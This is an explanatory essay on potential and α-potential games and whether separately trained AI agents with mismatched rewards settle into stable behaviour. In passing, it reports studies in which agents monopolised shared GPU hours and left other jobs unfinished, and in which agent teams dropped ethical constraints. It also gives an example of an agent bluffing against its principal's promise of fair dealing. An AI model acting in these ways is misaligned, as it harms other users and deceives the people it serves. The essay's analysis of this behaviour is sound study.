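# Potential games and the stability of separately trained AI systems with mismatched rewards

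## Games, equilibrium and the argument to be tested

In a potential game, a single function of all players' behaviour, the potential function, changes by exactly as much as a player's reward whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. Drivers choosing routes on congested roads play a game of this kind. The idea is useful because players who each pursue their own reward all increase the same function without having agreed to, and they stop where none of them can do better by changing alone. In a looser version, the α-potential game, the change in the function can differ from the change in the player's reward by at most α.

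The looser version can be applied to artificial intelligence. Different developers train AI systems on different rewards, and those systems then interact in the same markets, computing clusters and shared documents. The argument is that if their rewards differ only a little, the systems will settle into stable behaviour, so nobody needs to train them together. This argument rests on several claims, some of them theorems and some of them guesses about real systems, and separating them takes a little game theory.

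### Players, rewards and equilibrium

A game has players, each with a set of actions. A joint action consists of one action from each player, and it determines a numerical reward for every player. A player's reward can therefore depend on what all the others do.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two autonomous vehicles each choose between the autobahn, which gives a reward of 6, and a beachfront road, which gives 2. If both pick the same road, they slow each other down, which lowers each vehicle's reward by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. In each cell below, vehicle 1's reward comes first.

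| | Vehicle 2: autobahn | Vehicle 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1: autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Vehicle 1: beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Start with both vehicles on the autobahn, at 3 each. A vehicle that leaves for the beachfront while the other stays put gets 2. Such a move, in which one player changes its behaviour and all the others stay as they are, is a unilateral deviation, and here it does not pay. A joint action from which no player can gain by a unilateral deviation is a Nash equilibrium. Write aᵢ for player i's action, a₋ᵢ for everybody else's and uᵢ for player i's reward. Then a* is a Nash equilibrium if

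uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every action aᵢ.

John Nash defined equilibrium in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise over their actions.

The approximate version subtracts a tolerance ε from the right-hand side. A joint action is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by a unilateral deviation. If vehicle 1 is on the autobahn and vehicle 2 is on the beachfront, vehicle 1 cannot gain by moving and vehicle 2 could go from 2 to 3, so this is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 1. If both vehicles are on the beachfront, either could gain 6 by leaving, so this is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 6. Every joint action is an ε-Nash equilibrium for a large enough ε, so the term "approximate equilibrium" is informative only when we know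 how large ε is compared with the rewards at stake.

The table also shows that an equilibrium need not give the highest total reward. The rewards add up to 6 when both vehicles take the autobahn, but to 8 when there is one on each road. A game can also have several equilibria, and Nash noted that the players' rewards can differ from one equilibrium to another, except in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

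The existence of an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that players will find it. In general games, computing one is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in a class that researchers believe has no fast general method. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that no learning rule meeting a minimal set of conditions can lead players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A potential function makes the search for an equilibrium far more tractable by turning it into the maximisation of a single function, as *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) explains.

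### Games played over many steps

In a queue for computing time, unlike on the roads, which are the same every morning, what an agent does now changes what everybody faces an hour later. A Markov game models this dependence. At each step the game is in some state s, the players choose a joint action a, each player receives a reward uᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Lloyd Shapley introduced these games as stochastic games, and Fink later showed that they have equilibria for any number of players. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) recount this history in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

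A player in a Markov game needs a plan for every state, and that plan is its policy: πᵢ(aᵢ | s) is the probability that player i takes action aᵢ in state s. (In the standard theory a policy depends on the current state only and ignores how the game got there.) The player also needs some way to trade rewards now against rewards later. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, does this by giving a reward k steps ahead the weight γᵏ. A reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to

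1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The long-run value of a joint policy π to player i, starting from state s, is the expected discounted sum of its rewards:

Vᵢ(s, π) = E[ u⁰ᵢ + γu¹ᵢ + γ²u²ᵢ + … ],

where uᵏᵢ is the reward that player i receives at step k. Equilibrium carries over with policies in place of actions and long-run values in place of rewards. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, whose theorems carry much of the argument below, call a joint policy an ε-stationary Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its long-run value by more than ε through a unilateral deviation, wherever the game starts.

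Repetition changes what counts as a small ε. Suppose the two vehicles repeat their choice every morning with γ = 0.9, one always taking the autobahn and the other always taking the beachfront. The second vehicle has a long-run value of 20 and could get 30 on the autobahn. Its gain from switching is therefore 10, compared with 1 in a single round, and would be 100 with γ = 0.99.

### Systems from different developers

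"Separately trained" means here that each developer trained its own system on that system's own reward, and nobody trained the systems together. The systems usually also answer to different principals. Qian, Fang and Li (2026) define a principal in *MPAC* as whoever an agent acts for and is accountable to, such as a user, a team or a company. In the settings they consider, no principal has authority over the others' agents, so no one person can impose a solution to a dispute. Their examples include two engineers' coding agents working on one repository and competing teams' agents sharing a computing cluster.

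The cluster makes a good test case, and *SCARCE* (2026) describes an experiment close to it. Several coding agents, each with its own task and its own hard deadline, need a single execution resource that only one of them can use at a time. Each agent starts with a budget of credits and bids for time slots. Bids are public; remaining budgets and deadlines are private. Now suppose that the agents come from different developers. The players are the agents, an action is a bid together with a requested slot, and the state consists of the queue, the credits left and the deadlines. Each agent's reward comes from finishing its own task on time. (Strictly speaking, the private budgets make this a Markov game in which no player sees the whole state, which is harder to analyse.)

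Organisations seem to rarely connect AI agents on purpose. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found this when they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. But the organisations' agents do encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. When agents deal with other companies, the other side is often still human. For example, the firm Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with people at Walmart's suppliers. Interaction between automated systems is more advanced in pricing, where retailers' systems change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices.

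Reid and colleagues also note that counterparties are likely to rent their models from the same few providers. Two "separately trained" agents may therefore share most of their training and differ only in their instructions.

### Two kinds of reward mismatch

Reward mismatch can mean a difference between the rewards of two systems, or between a system's reward and what its principal wants. Many discussions conflate the two, which is a serious mistake here because the theory of potential games deals only with mismatch between systems. The definitions of equilibrium above use the rewards that the players actually pursue and do not mention principals.

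Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of control from problems of cooperation. The problem is one of control if a vehicle takes the autobahn when its passenger would prefer the view from the beachfront, and one of cooperation if two vehicles each serve their passengers faithfully but still jam the same road. Either problem can also come from incompetence, without any mismatch. Reid and colleagues draw a similar distinction in commercial settings, between organisations whose interests diverge and an agent that misreads its own organisation's intentions, such as one that bluffs in a negotiation after its principal has promised fair dealing.

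Either mismatch can occur without the other. Two systems might have identical rewards that neither principal would endorse. Game theorists call a game with identical rewards a team game, and it is among the best-behaved kinds of game. Or each system's reward might match its principal's goals perfectly while the principals want opposite things. Reducing one mismatch can therefore make the other worse. If two rival retailers each adjust their pricing agent's reward until it matches the retailer's goals exactly, the agents' rewards will conflict as much as the retailers' goals do.

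### The argument

With these terms in hand, the hopeful argument about separately trained systems looks like this:

1. The systems' rewards are all close to one common reward.
2. This closeness makes the game they play an α-potential game with a small α.
3. Systems that learn independently in such a game reach an approximate equilibrium.
4. That equilibrium is worth having.

Therefore, separately trained systems with slightly mismatched rewards will settle into stable and acceptable behaviour if left to learn on their own. The first two premises concern mismatch between systems, while mismatch between a system and its principal does not come up until the fourth.

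The premises can fail separately. Guo and colleagues make the first one precise by writing each player's reward as a common reward plus a personal term whose size never exceeds κ, the reward bias bound, in any state and for any joint action. If two systems' rewards both lie within κ of the common reward, they lie within 2κ of each other, so κ is at least half the largest gap between any two systems' rewards. When each agent on the cluster gets a reward of 1 if its own job runs and 0 if another's does, the gap is 1 and κ is at least 1/2. A common reward that is always 1/2, whatever the agents do, achieves that minimum, so agents with purely selfish rewards of this sort are not close to a common reward in any useful sense.

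Even so, the second premise's conclusion can still hold. In the vehicle game the largest gap is 4 (one vehicle gets 6, the other 2), so κ is at least 2, a third of the highest reward on offer. But we can assign the number 7 to the outcome with both vehicles on the autobahn, 6 to either outcome with one on each road, and 0 to the outcome with both on the beachfront. When one vehicle switches roads alone, this number changes by exactly what that vehicle gains or loses, so α is zero. A game can therefore have a small α even when its rewards are not close to a common reward. The main risk for the second premise is that α may not be small. Guo and colleagues proved that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions is an α-potential game for some α, so the label alone is uninformative. Their general bound on α also becomes very loose as γ approaches 1, even when κ is tiny.

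The third premise is about learning. In independent learning, as defined in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), each player sees only its own actions, observations and rewards, updates its own policy, and shares nothing with other players or a central trainer. Guo and colleagues analysed one such method and bounded the average amount that the player with the most to gain could gain by deviating alone. More training shrinks part of that bound, but another part, which grows with α and the number of players, remains however long training lasts. *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (2026) states the general pattern that a smaller α gives tighter guarantees. These theorems apply to particular update rules, which developers need not use. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in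 *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that equilibrium in alignment research matters in practice only if the learning that people actually run converges to it.

Suppose that all of this goes well. The vehicles still end up together on the autobahn, at their only equilibrium, with a total of 6 where 8 was available. Sourbut and colleagues proved that matters can be much worse. They constructed a family of two-player games, each with a single equilibrium, in which every system serves its principal perfectly and the systems' preferences become ever more alike as the number of actions grows. The principals' loss nevertheless approaches the entire range between the ideal and the worst welfare. (Their measure of likeness is not κ, so this does not contradict any theorem about α.)

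Experiments with language models suggest the same conclusion, and one of them uses nearly the cluster case. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated agents that competed for a limited supply of cheap GPU hours and could pay a fee for priority. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap hours and pushed the others into slower or unaffordable service, and some jobs never finished. Across the paper's experiments on competition, telling agents to behave fairly was often not enough when the rules of the environment still rewarded unfairness. The paper describes the outcomes as equilibria that harm the system, but this is an interpretation of what the agents did, and nobody checked every possible deviation.

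Even agents that work for the same principal can be less aligned as a team than individually. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams met business goals better but followed their ethical specifications less well. The main causes appeared to be coordination failures and the splitting of tasks, which led sub-agents to drop ethical constraints that applied to the whole task. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to interaction itself. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which cites the result in support of its thesis, concedes that no study of this kind has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Some of the damage may therefore come from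 a mismatch between each agent and its principal that existed before the agents interacted.

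## Exact potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave potential games their name and most of their basic theory in *Potential Games* (1996). In symbols, a function Φ that assigns one number to each joint action is an exact potential if

Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every player i, every pair of its actions and every a₋ᵢ. A game with such a function is an exact potential game. The players do not need to know Φ, or even that it exists. They look only at their own rewards.

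### Congestion games

The idea is older than the name. In *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973), the economist Robert Rosenthal studied players who choose among shared resources, such as roads. What a resource gives to each of its users depends only on how many users it has. Write cᵣ(k) for the reward that each user gets from resource r when k players use it. A player may use several resources at once, like the stretches of road that make up a route, and its reward is then the sum. Games of this kind are congestion games, and Rosenthal found a potential for all of them:

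Φ(a) = the sum, over all resources r, of cᵣ(1) + cᵣ(2) + … + cᵣ(nᵣ),

where nᵣ is the number of players using r under the joint action a.

The game with two vehicles is a congestion game: the autobahn has cᵣ(1) = 6 and cᵣ(2) = 3, and the beachfront road has cᵣ(1) = 2 and cᵣ(2) = 0. Rosenthal's formula therefore gives

- 6 + 3 = 9 with both vehicles on the autobahn,
- 6 + 2 = 8 with one vehicle on each road,
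- 2 + 0 = 2 with both on the beachfront.

Start with both on the beachfront. If vehicle 1 leaves for the autobahn, its reward goes from 0 to 6 and Φ goes from 2 to 8. If vehicle 2 then follows, its reward goes from 2 to 3 and Φ from 8 to 9. The changes match each time. (The numbers 7, 6 and 0 used earlier for the same game are these numbers minus 2. Only changes in Φ matter, so we can add any constant to it.)

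The formula works in general because a player who leaves a resource removes the last term of that resource's sum, cᵣ(nᵣ), which is what the player was getting there, and a player who joins a resource adds a term equal to what it will now get. Φ is the sum of what each player would have received on arrival if the players had arrived one at a time. We can treat the player who moves as the last to arrive because all users of a resource get the same amount.

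This also explains why Φ is not the total reward. With both vehicles on the autobahn, Φ still includes 6 for the first arrival, although that vehicle now gets only 3. Φ omits the harm a newcomer does to the players already there, just as the newcomer's own reward does.

### Peaks and improvement paths

A finite game has finitely many joint actions, so at least one of them, a*, gives Φ its highest value. If a player could gain by deviating alone from a*, Φ would rise by the same amount, which is impossible at its maximum. So a* is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. Nash's general theorem does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, because some games have none.

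By the same reasoning, any joint action from which no unilateral deviation raises Φ is a pure equilibrium, even if Φ is higher elsewhere. If Φ at some joint action is within ε of its maximum, no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, because Φ would rise by the same amount as the player's gain, and it can rise by at most ε. With one vehicle on each road, Φ is 8 and its maximum is 9, and the most that either vehicle can gain is 1.

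Suppose the players change their actions one at a time, in any order, and each does so only when they gain by it. Each move raises Φ, so the players can never return to a joint action they have left. There are only finitely many joint actions, so the process must stop, and it can stop only where nobody can gain by a unilateral deviation. Monderer and Shapley called this the finite improvement property. It holds even if the players don't choose their best available action at each turn.

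The argument above only rules out visiting the same joint action twice, so the process can still take a long time to stop. Ten players with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions. If every improvement is worth at least some positive amount δ, a better limit on the number of moves is the gap between the highest and lowest values of Φ, divided by δ.

It also matters that the players take turns. Suppose two agents each choose one of two identical machines, and a machine gives 2 to a lone user but nothing to two users. If both start on machine A and switch at the same time, they collide on machine B, and they can keep switching together forever, even though each switch would have helped the agent making it if the other had stayed put. Φ stays at 2 while they share a machine, but would be 4 if they used different ones.

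### Splitting each reward in two

An exact potential puts a strong condition on rewards, which is easiest to see by subtraction. Take player i's reward and subtract Φ. When player i alone changes its action, both quantities change by the same amount and the difference stays as it was. So the difference cannot depend on player i's own action, and we can write

uᵢ(a) = Φ(a) + dᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where dᵢ depends only on what the others do. Conversely, any game whose rewards have this form has the exact potential Φ, because dᵢ drops out whenever player i compares two of its own actions.

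For vehicle 1, the difference is −6 when vehicle 2 is on the autobahn (3 − 9 or 2 − 8) and −2 when vehicle 2 is on the beachfront (6 − 8 or 0 − 2). Vehicle 1's own choice of route doesn't affect the difference.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) calls such terms nonstrategic. Two games that differ only in nonstrategic terms have the same equilibria, because equilibrium depends only on what a player gains by changing its own action. An exact potential game therefore gives each player the same incentives as a team game in which every player's reward is Φ.

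The reward bias bound κ can be as large as we like while α stays at zero. If vehicle 1 receives a bonus of 1,000 whenever vehicle 2 takes the beachfront road, the vehicles' rewards differ by up to 1,004, so κ is at least 502. But vehicle 1's own choice of road doesn't affect the bonus, so the old Φ is still an exact potential, however large the bonus is.

The decomposition also leads to a converse of Rosenthal's result. Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite exact potential game is equivalent to some congestion game, in the sense that a congestion game exists with the same players, the same actions up to their names and the same rewards. One way to build it uses two sets of resources:

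- For each joint action b, create a resource that player i uses whenever it plays its part bᵢ. The resource gives Φ(b) to each user if all the players use it, and nothing otherwise. At any joint action, exactly one of these resources pays out, and every player receives Φ.
- For each player i and each combination b₋ᵢ of the others' actions, create a resource that player i always uses and that any other player j uses unless it plays bⱼ. The resource gives dᵢ(b₋ᵢ) to a lone user and nothing to a larger number. It pays out only when the others play exactly b₋ᵢ, and then only to player i.

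The rewards add up to Φ + dᵢ, as required. For the two vehicles, this construction takes eight invented resources to reproduce a game that needed only two roads. Some of these invented resources give no reward unless every player uses them, whereas a road gets worse as more players use it. So the equivalence does not mean that every potential game resembles traffic. Its main use is to show that a game has an exact potential if players share resources and each resource gives all its users the same reward, based only on how many there are.

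### The four-cycle test

Monderer and Shapley found a way to test whether a game has an exact potential using only its rewards, without searching for Φ. The test uses cycles of four moves by two players, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. Player 1 switches from x to x′, player 2 switches from y to y′, player 1 returns to x, and player 2 returns to y. The game has an exact potential if and only if, for every such cycle, the changes in the moving player's reward at each step sum to zero.

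If Φ exists, the sums must be zero, because the gains equal the changes in Φ and Φ returns to its starting value. To prove the converse, *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) constructs Φ with a path argument. It sets Φ to zero at some starting joint action and defines its value at any other as the sum of the movers' gains along a path of unilateral deviations from the start. This definition works only if all paths to the same joint action give the same total. We can turn one path into another by repeatedly swapping two consecutive moves by different players, and a swap leaves the total unchanged exactly when the corresponding four-cycle sums to zero.

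At most two players change strategies in the test. *On Potential Equations of Finite Games* (2015) states the equivalent result that a finite game has a potential if and only if every two-player game inside it has one.

Take a coordination game first. Two players each choose O or F and get nothing unless they agree. If both choose O, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2; if both choose F, the rewards are 2 and 3. Candogan and colleagues use this game, traditionally known as the battle of the sexes. Starting from both at O:

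| Move | Mover's reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to F | 3 → 0 | −3 |
| Player 2 switches to F | 0 → 3 | +3 |
| Player 1 returns to O | 2 → 0 | −2 |
| Player 2 returns to O | 0 → 2 | +2 |

The sum is zero, so the game has an exact potential. The potential is 3 when both players choose O, 3 when both choose F, and 1 and 0 for the two ways of disagreeing. The two outcomes where they agree are therefore peaks of the potential, and these are the game's two pure equilibria. The players prefer different equilibria, and the potential does not determine which one they will reach.

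In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 to player 2 if they don't. Start with two heads. Player 2 switches to tails and goes from −1 to 1, a gain of 2. The coins no longer match, so player 1 switches to tails and also gains 2. Player 2 then gains 2 by going back to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by following. The gains sum to 8. A potential would have to rise by 8 and end up where it started, so there is none. Each step was also an improvement, which means that the players can go round forever, and the game has no pure equilibrium. (When Candogan and colleagues split a game into a potential part and a cyclical part, matching pennies has no potential part at all.)

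Rearranging the test's equation shows that player 2's choice must change player 1's gain from switching by the same amount that player 1's choice changes player 2's gain. For either vehicle, the autobahn beats the beachfront by 6 if the other vehicle is on the beachfront and by 1 if the other is on the autobahn. The other vehicle's choice changes the gain by 5 in both cases, so the game passes. Every two-player, two-action game that looks the same from either side passes for this reason, including the prisoner's dilemma.

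Rewards that don't depend on what the other players do have no effect on the test. If vehicle 1's passenger loves the sea and gets a bonus of 2 on the beachfront road however crowded it is, the bonus cancels around the cycle. But if crowding bothers vehicle 2 less, so that it gets 5 on a shared autobahn instead of 3, its swing is now 3 while vehicle 1's is still 5, and the game no longer has an exact potential. The most useful thing the test shows about mismatched rewards, it seems to me, is that players can differ in taste without losing the exact potential, but not in how strongly they react to each other.

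### Games with arbitrary rewards

A game with two players and two actions each has eight rewards, two in each of four cells, and the test imposes one equation on them. Once seven of the rewards are set, the equation allows only one value for the eighth. If the rewards come from something like a random draw over a continuous range, the probability of hitting that value is zero. Larger games must satisfy more equations to pass. Candogan and colleagues' count of dimensions gives (h − 1)² independent equations for two players with h actions each, which is 81 for ten actions, and 4,097 for ten players with two actions each.

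Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, drew a million random games at each of several sizes and scored them from 0 to 1, where only exact potential games score 1. The average score fell as they added players or actions. A familiar game such as the battle of the sexes isn't always an exact potential game either. Bichler and colleagues used different payoffs for it, and their version scored 0.94, close to an exact potential game but not one.

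Real rewards are not random draws, and their structure can make them satisfy thousands of equations at once, as when a machine slows all its users equally. But when systems are trained separately, small independent errors in the rewards they learn will almost surely break some of these equations, even if the developers' intended rewards satisfy them all. An exact potential is therefore too much to expect, and the practical question is how large the violations are.

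### Weighted and ordinal potentials

Another response is to weaken the condition on Φ. In a weighted potential game, each player i has a positive weight wᵢ, and its gain from a unilateral deviation equals wᵢ times the change in Φ. *On Coset Weighted Potential Game* (2019) points out that dividing each player's rewards by its weight turns the game into an exact potential game. The vehicles with swings of 5 and 3 have a weighted potential with those numbers as weights.

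Weights suit separately trained systems well because their developers may measure reward in different units. Doubling one system's reward leaves its preferences unchanged but can leave the game without an exact potential, and a weight for that system corrects for the change. The rescaling preserves the finite improvement property and all equilibria, including those in which players randomise. With weights, however, Φ no longer measures every player's gains on the same scale.

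Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) state in *Regular Potential Games* that weighted potential games also have zero volume among all games of a given size. This is right for larger games but wrong for two players with two actions each. In that case, a weighted potential has to satisfy only one equation and the ratio of the weights is free, so one exists whenever the two players' swings have the same sign. This happens half the time when rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution.

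An ordinal potential keeps only the direction of change: Φ rises under a unilateral deviation if and only if the mover gains. A generalised ordinal potential requires still less. Φ must rise whenever the mover gains, but it may do anything when the mover is indifferent. The difference sounds pedantic, but it matters in a simple version of the bidding on the computing cluster. Two agents bid 1, 2 or 3 credits for a slot worth 6 to each of them. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid, and a coin flip settles ties. Their expected rewards are:

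| | Agent 2 bids 1 | Agent 2 bids 2 | Agent 2 bids 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 bids 1 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 bids 2 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 bids 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Suppose that agent 1 bids 1 and agent 2 bids 3. Agent 2 is overpaying, so it cuts its bid to 2 and gains 1. Agent 1 matches the bid and gains 2. Agent 2 goes back up to 3 and gains 1. Agent 1 now loses with any bid below 3, so it returns to 1 with no gain or loss. The gains around this cycle sum to 4, so the game has no exact potential. It has no ordinal potential either. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) states that an ordinal potential exists if and only if the game has no cycle in which some movers gain and none lose.

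Yet if the agents move one at a time and only for a strict gain, they always stop, with both bidding 3. The auction has a generalised ordinal potential, and *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a simple way to construct it. Φ at each joint action is minus the length of the longest sequence of improvements that starts there. Each improvement leaves a longest remaining sequence that is at least one step shorter, so Φ rises. In the auction, Φ climbs from −5 when both agents bid 1 to 0 when both bid 3. This construction works for any finite game without cycles of strict improvements, so a finite game has a generalised ordinal potential if and only if it has the finite improvement property. The indifferent step is still a concern for learning agents, because an agent that loses with either bid gets no signal to prefer one and can drift between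 them.

Both ordinal versions lose the size of gains. This matters when players randomise, because expected rewards average over gains of different sizes, and it matters for approximate equilibrium:

| Potential | When player i deviates alone | If Φ is within ε of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Φ changes by player i's gain | Player i can gain at most ε |
| Weighted | Player i's gain is wᵢ times the change in Φ | Player i can gain at most wᵢε |
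| Ordinal | Φ rises if and only if player i gains | No limit on player i's gain |
| Generalised ordinal | Φ rises whenever player i gains | No limit on player i's gain |

Even the finite improvement property is rare in large games without special structure. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, studied games in which no player is ever indifferent between two of its actions. They showed that, among those with a pure equilibrium, the share with no best-response cycles is at most e^(−cn2ⁿ), where n is the number of players and c is some positive constant. This bound shrinks extremely fast as n grows.

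But players may still reach an equilibrium in a game without a potential. Johnston and colleagues also proved that, when there are many players relative to the number of actions, best responses can lead from any joint action that is not an equilibrium to any pure equilibrium in all but a tiny share of these games. In the games where this holds, play reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 if each player randomly either switches to its best response or keeps its current action in each round. The theorem gives no limit on how long this takes, and it describes games that are typical in a mathematical sense, which need not resemble the games that AI systems play. Still, the absence of a potential removes only one reason to expect stability, and is not evidence that behaviour will be unstable.

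## Approximate potential games and the meaning of α

Suppose again that crowding bothers vehicle 2 less, so that it gets 5 on a shared autobahn while vehicle 1 gets 3. The gains around the four-cycle then sum to 2 instead of zero, so the game has no exact potential. But this function comes close:

| Value of Φ | Vehicle 2: autobahn | Vehicle 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1: autobahn | 8 | 5.5 |
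| Vehicle 1: beachfront | 6.5 | 0 |

If vehicle 1 leaves the shared autobahn, it loses 1 and Φ falls by 1.5. If vehicle 2 joins vehicle 1 on the autobahn, it gains 3 and Φ rises by 2.5. For any move by either vehicle, from any cell, the change in Φ differs from the change in the mover's reward by exactly 1/2.

In general, Φ is an α-potential function if

| [Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] − [uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] | ≤ α

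for every player i, every pair of its actions and every a₋ᵢ. A game with such a function is an α-potential game. The vehicles play a 1/2-potential game. They also play a 1-potential game, since an error of at most 1/2 is at most 1, so "the α of a game" will mean the smallest value that any Φ achieves. The bound still holds when players randomise, because the expected error is then an average of errors that are each at most α.

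### Spreading the error around a cycle

No other Φ gives a smaller maximum error for these vehicles. The changes in any Φ around the four-cycle sum to zero, but the vehicles' gains sum to 2. The four errors therefore sum to 2, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A game with two players and two actions each has only one such cycle, so its α is always the absolute value of the sum of the gains around that cycle, divided by four.

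This way of measuring the error comes from Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*. They define the maximum pairwise difference between two games as the largest amount by which any player's gain from a unilateral deviation in one game differs from its gain in the other. A near-potential game is one that is close, in this sense, to an exact potential game. The measure compares gains and not rewards, so nonstrategic terms do not affect it. One of their examples is this game:

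| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 8, 2 | 8, 8 |
| Player 1: B | 2, 2 | 12, 10 |

Start with both players at A:

| Move | Mover's gain | Change in the best Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to B | −6 | −4 |
| Player 2 switches to B | +8 | +10 |
| Player 1 returns to A | −4 | −2 |
| Player 2 returns to A | −6 | −4 |
| Sum | −8 | 0 |

The absolute cycle sum is 8, so α = 8/4 = 2. The best Φ is 0 when both players choose A, −4 when only player 1 chooses B, 4 when only player 2 does, and 6 when both do. The movers' gains around the cycle sum to −8, and each change in Φ is 2 higher than the mover's gain, so the four changes sum to zero.

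Subtracting the last column from the middle one leaves the part of the game that Φ omits, which is itself a game. In it, the mover loses 2 at every step and gains 2 at every step in the opposite direction, as in matching pennies. In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan and colleagues proved that every finite game splits into a potential part, nonstrategic terms and a harmonic part, in which gains only run in cycles. Harmonic games almost never have a pure equilibrium, but they always have an equilibrium in which every player chooses among all its actions with equal probability. With two players, the potential part resembles a team game, and the harmonic part resembles a contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

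That earlier decomposition finds the closest potential game by minimising the sum of squared errors, whereas α depends on the largest error. The two methods give the same result for two players with two actions each, but can give different results in larger games.

Larger games also have more cycles. The average gain per move around any cycle is a lower bound on α, and by linear programming duality the highest of these averages equals α. In the auction for a computing slot, with bids of 1, 2 or 3 credits, suppose agent 1 bids 1 and agent 2 bids 2. Agent 1 raises its bid to 3 and gains 3. Agent 2 now loses anyway, so it gains nothing by dropping its bid to 1. Agent 1 then lowers its bid to 2 and gains 1. The same three moves with the roles reversed lead back to the start. The six gains sum to 8, an average of 4/3, which is the auction's α. No four-cycle in this auction averages more than 1.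 The four-cycle test therefore shows whether α is zero, but it can underestimate how large α is.

### What a peak of Φ guarantees

Let a* be a joint action at which Φ is within ε of its maximum. For any player i and any action aᵢ′,

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a*₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a*) ≤ Φ(aᵢ′, a*₋ᵢ) − Φ(a*) + α

≤ max Φ − Φ(a*) + α

≤ ε + α.

The first line follows from the definition of an α-potential function, and the last follows from the assumption about a*. No player can gain more than α + ε by deviating alone, so a* is an (α + ε)-Nash equilibrium.

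The bound can be exact. In the example from *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, suppose player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. Φ is then 4, which is 2 below its maximum, so the bound is 2 + 2 = 4, and player 1 gains exactly 4 by switching to B. At the peak, where both choose B, the bound is 2, but neither player can gain by switching. The peak can therefore be an equilibrium even when α is positive, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

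Chen and Zhang state the result with ε + 2α. This bound is correct but looser than necessary, because the proof involves only one deviation at a time, which introduces only one error. A factor of two is needed in a related lemma by Candogan and colleagues, which compares rewards instead of gains. If every reward in one game is within ε₀ of the corresponding reward in another, then an equilibrium of the first is a 2ε₀-Nash equilibrium of the second, because the rewards before and after a deviation can each be off by ε₀.

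Players do not need to find the global maximum of Φ to reach a nearly stable outcome. *NePPO* (2026), a paper on learning in games with mixed interests, proves that every equilibrium of the team game in which all players receive Φ is an α-Nash equilibrium of the original game. The proof uses only deviations from that equilibrium, so Φ may be badly wrong elsewhere. *NePPO* therefore looks for a Φ that is accurate around the equilibrium it leads to. This is enough to show that a particular equilibrium is nearly stable, but if players start far away, Φ must track their gains all the way there, which is what α measures.

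### Long-run values in place of rewards

The definition extends to Markov games if long-run values replace rewards. Guo and colleagues call Φ(s, π) an α-potential function if, for every starting state s and every unilateral change of policy, the change in Φ is within α of the change in the deviating player's long-run value. Each step of the proof above still applies.

The looser definition is needed more here than in one-shot games. Guo and colleagues note that hardly any realistic example is provably an exact Markov potential game. *An α-Potential Game Framework for N-Player Dynamic Games* (Guo, Li and Zhang, 2024) points out that a Markov game may not be an exact potential game overall even if it is one in every state. The split of rewards into Φ + dᵢ suggests why. Player i cannot change dᵢ within a single round, so dᵢ does not affect its incentives there, but over many rounds its actions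 help determine later states, which can change dᵢ. On the computing cluster, for example, an agent might not care how its bid affects the others now, yet care a great deal about the resulting queue.

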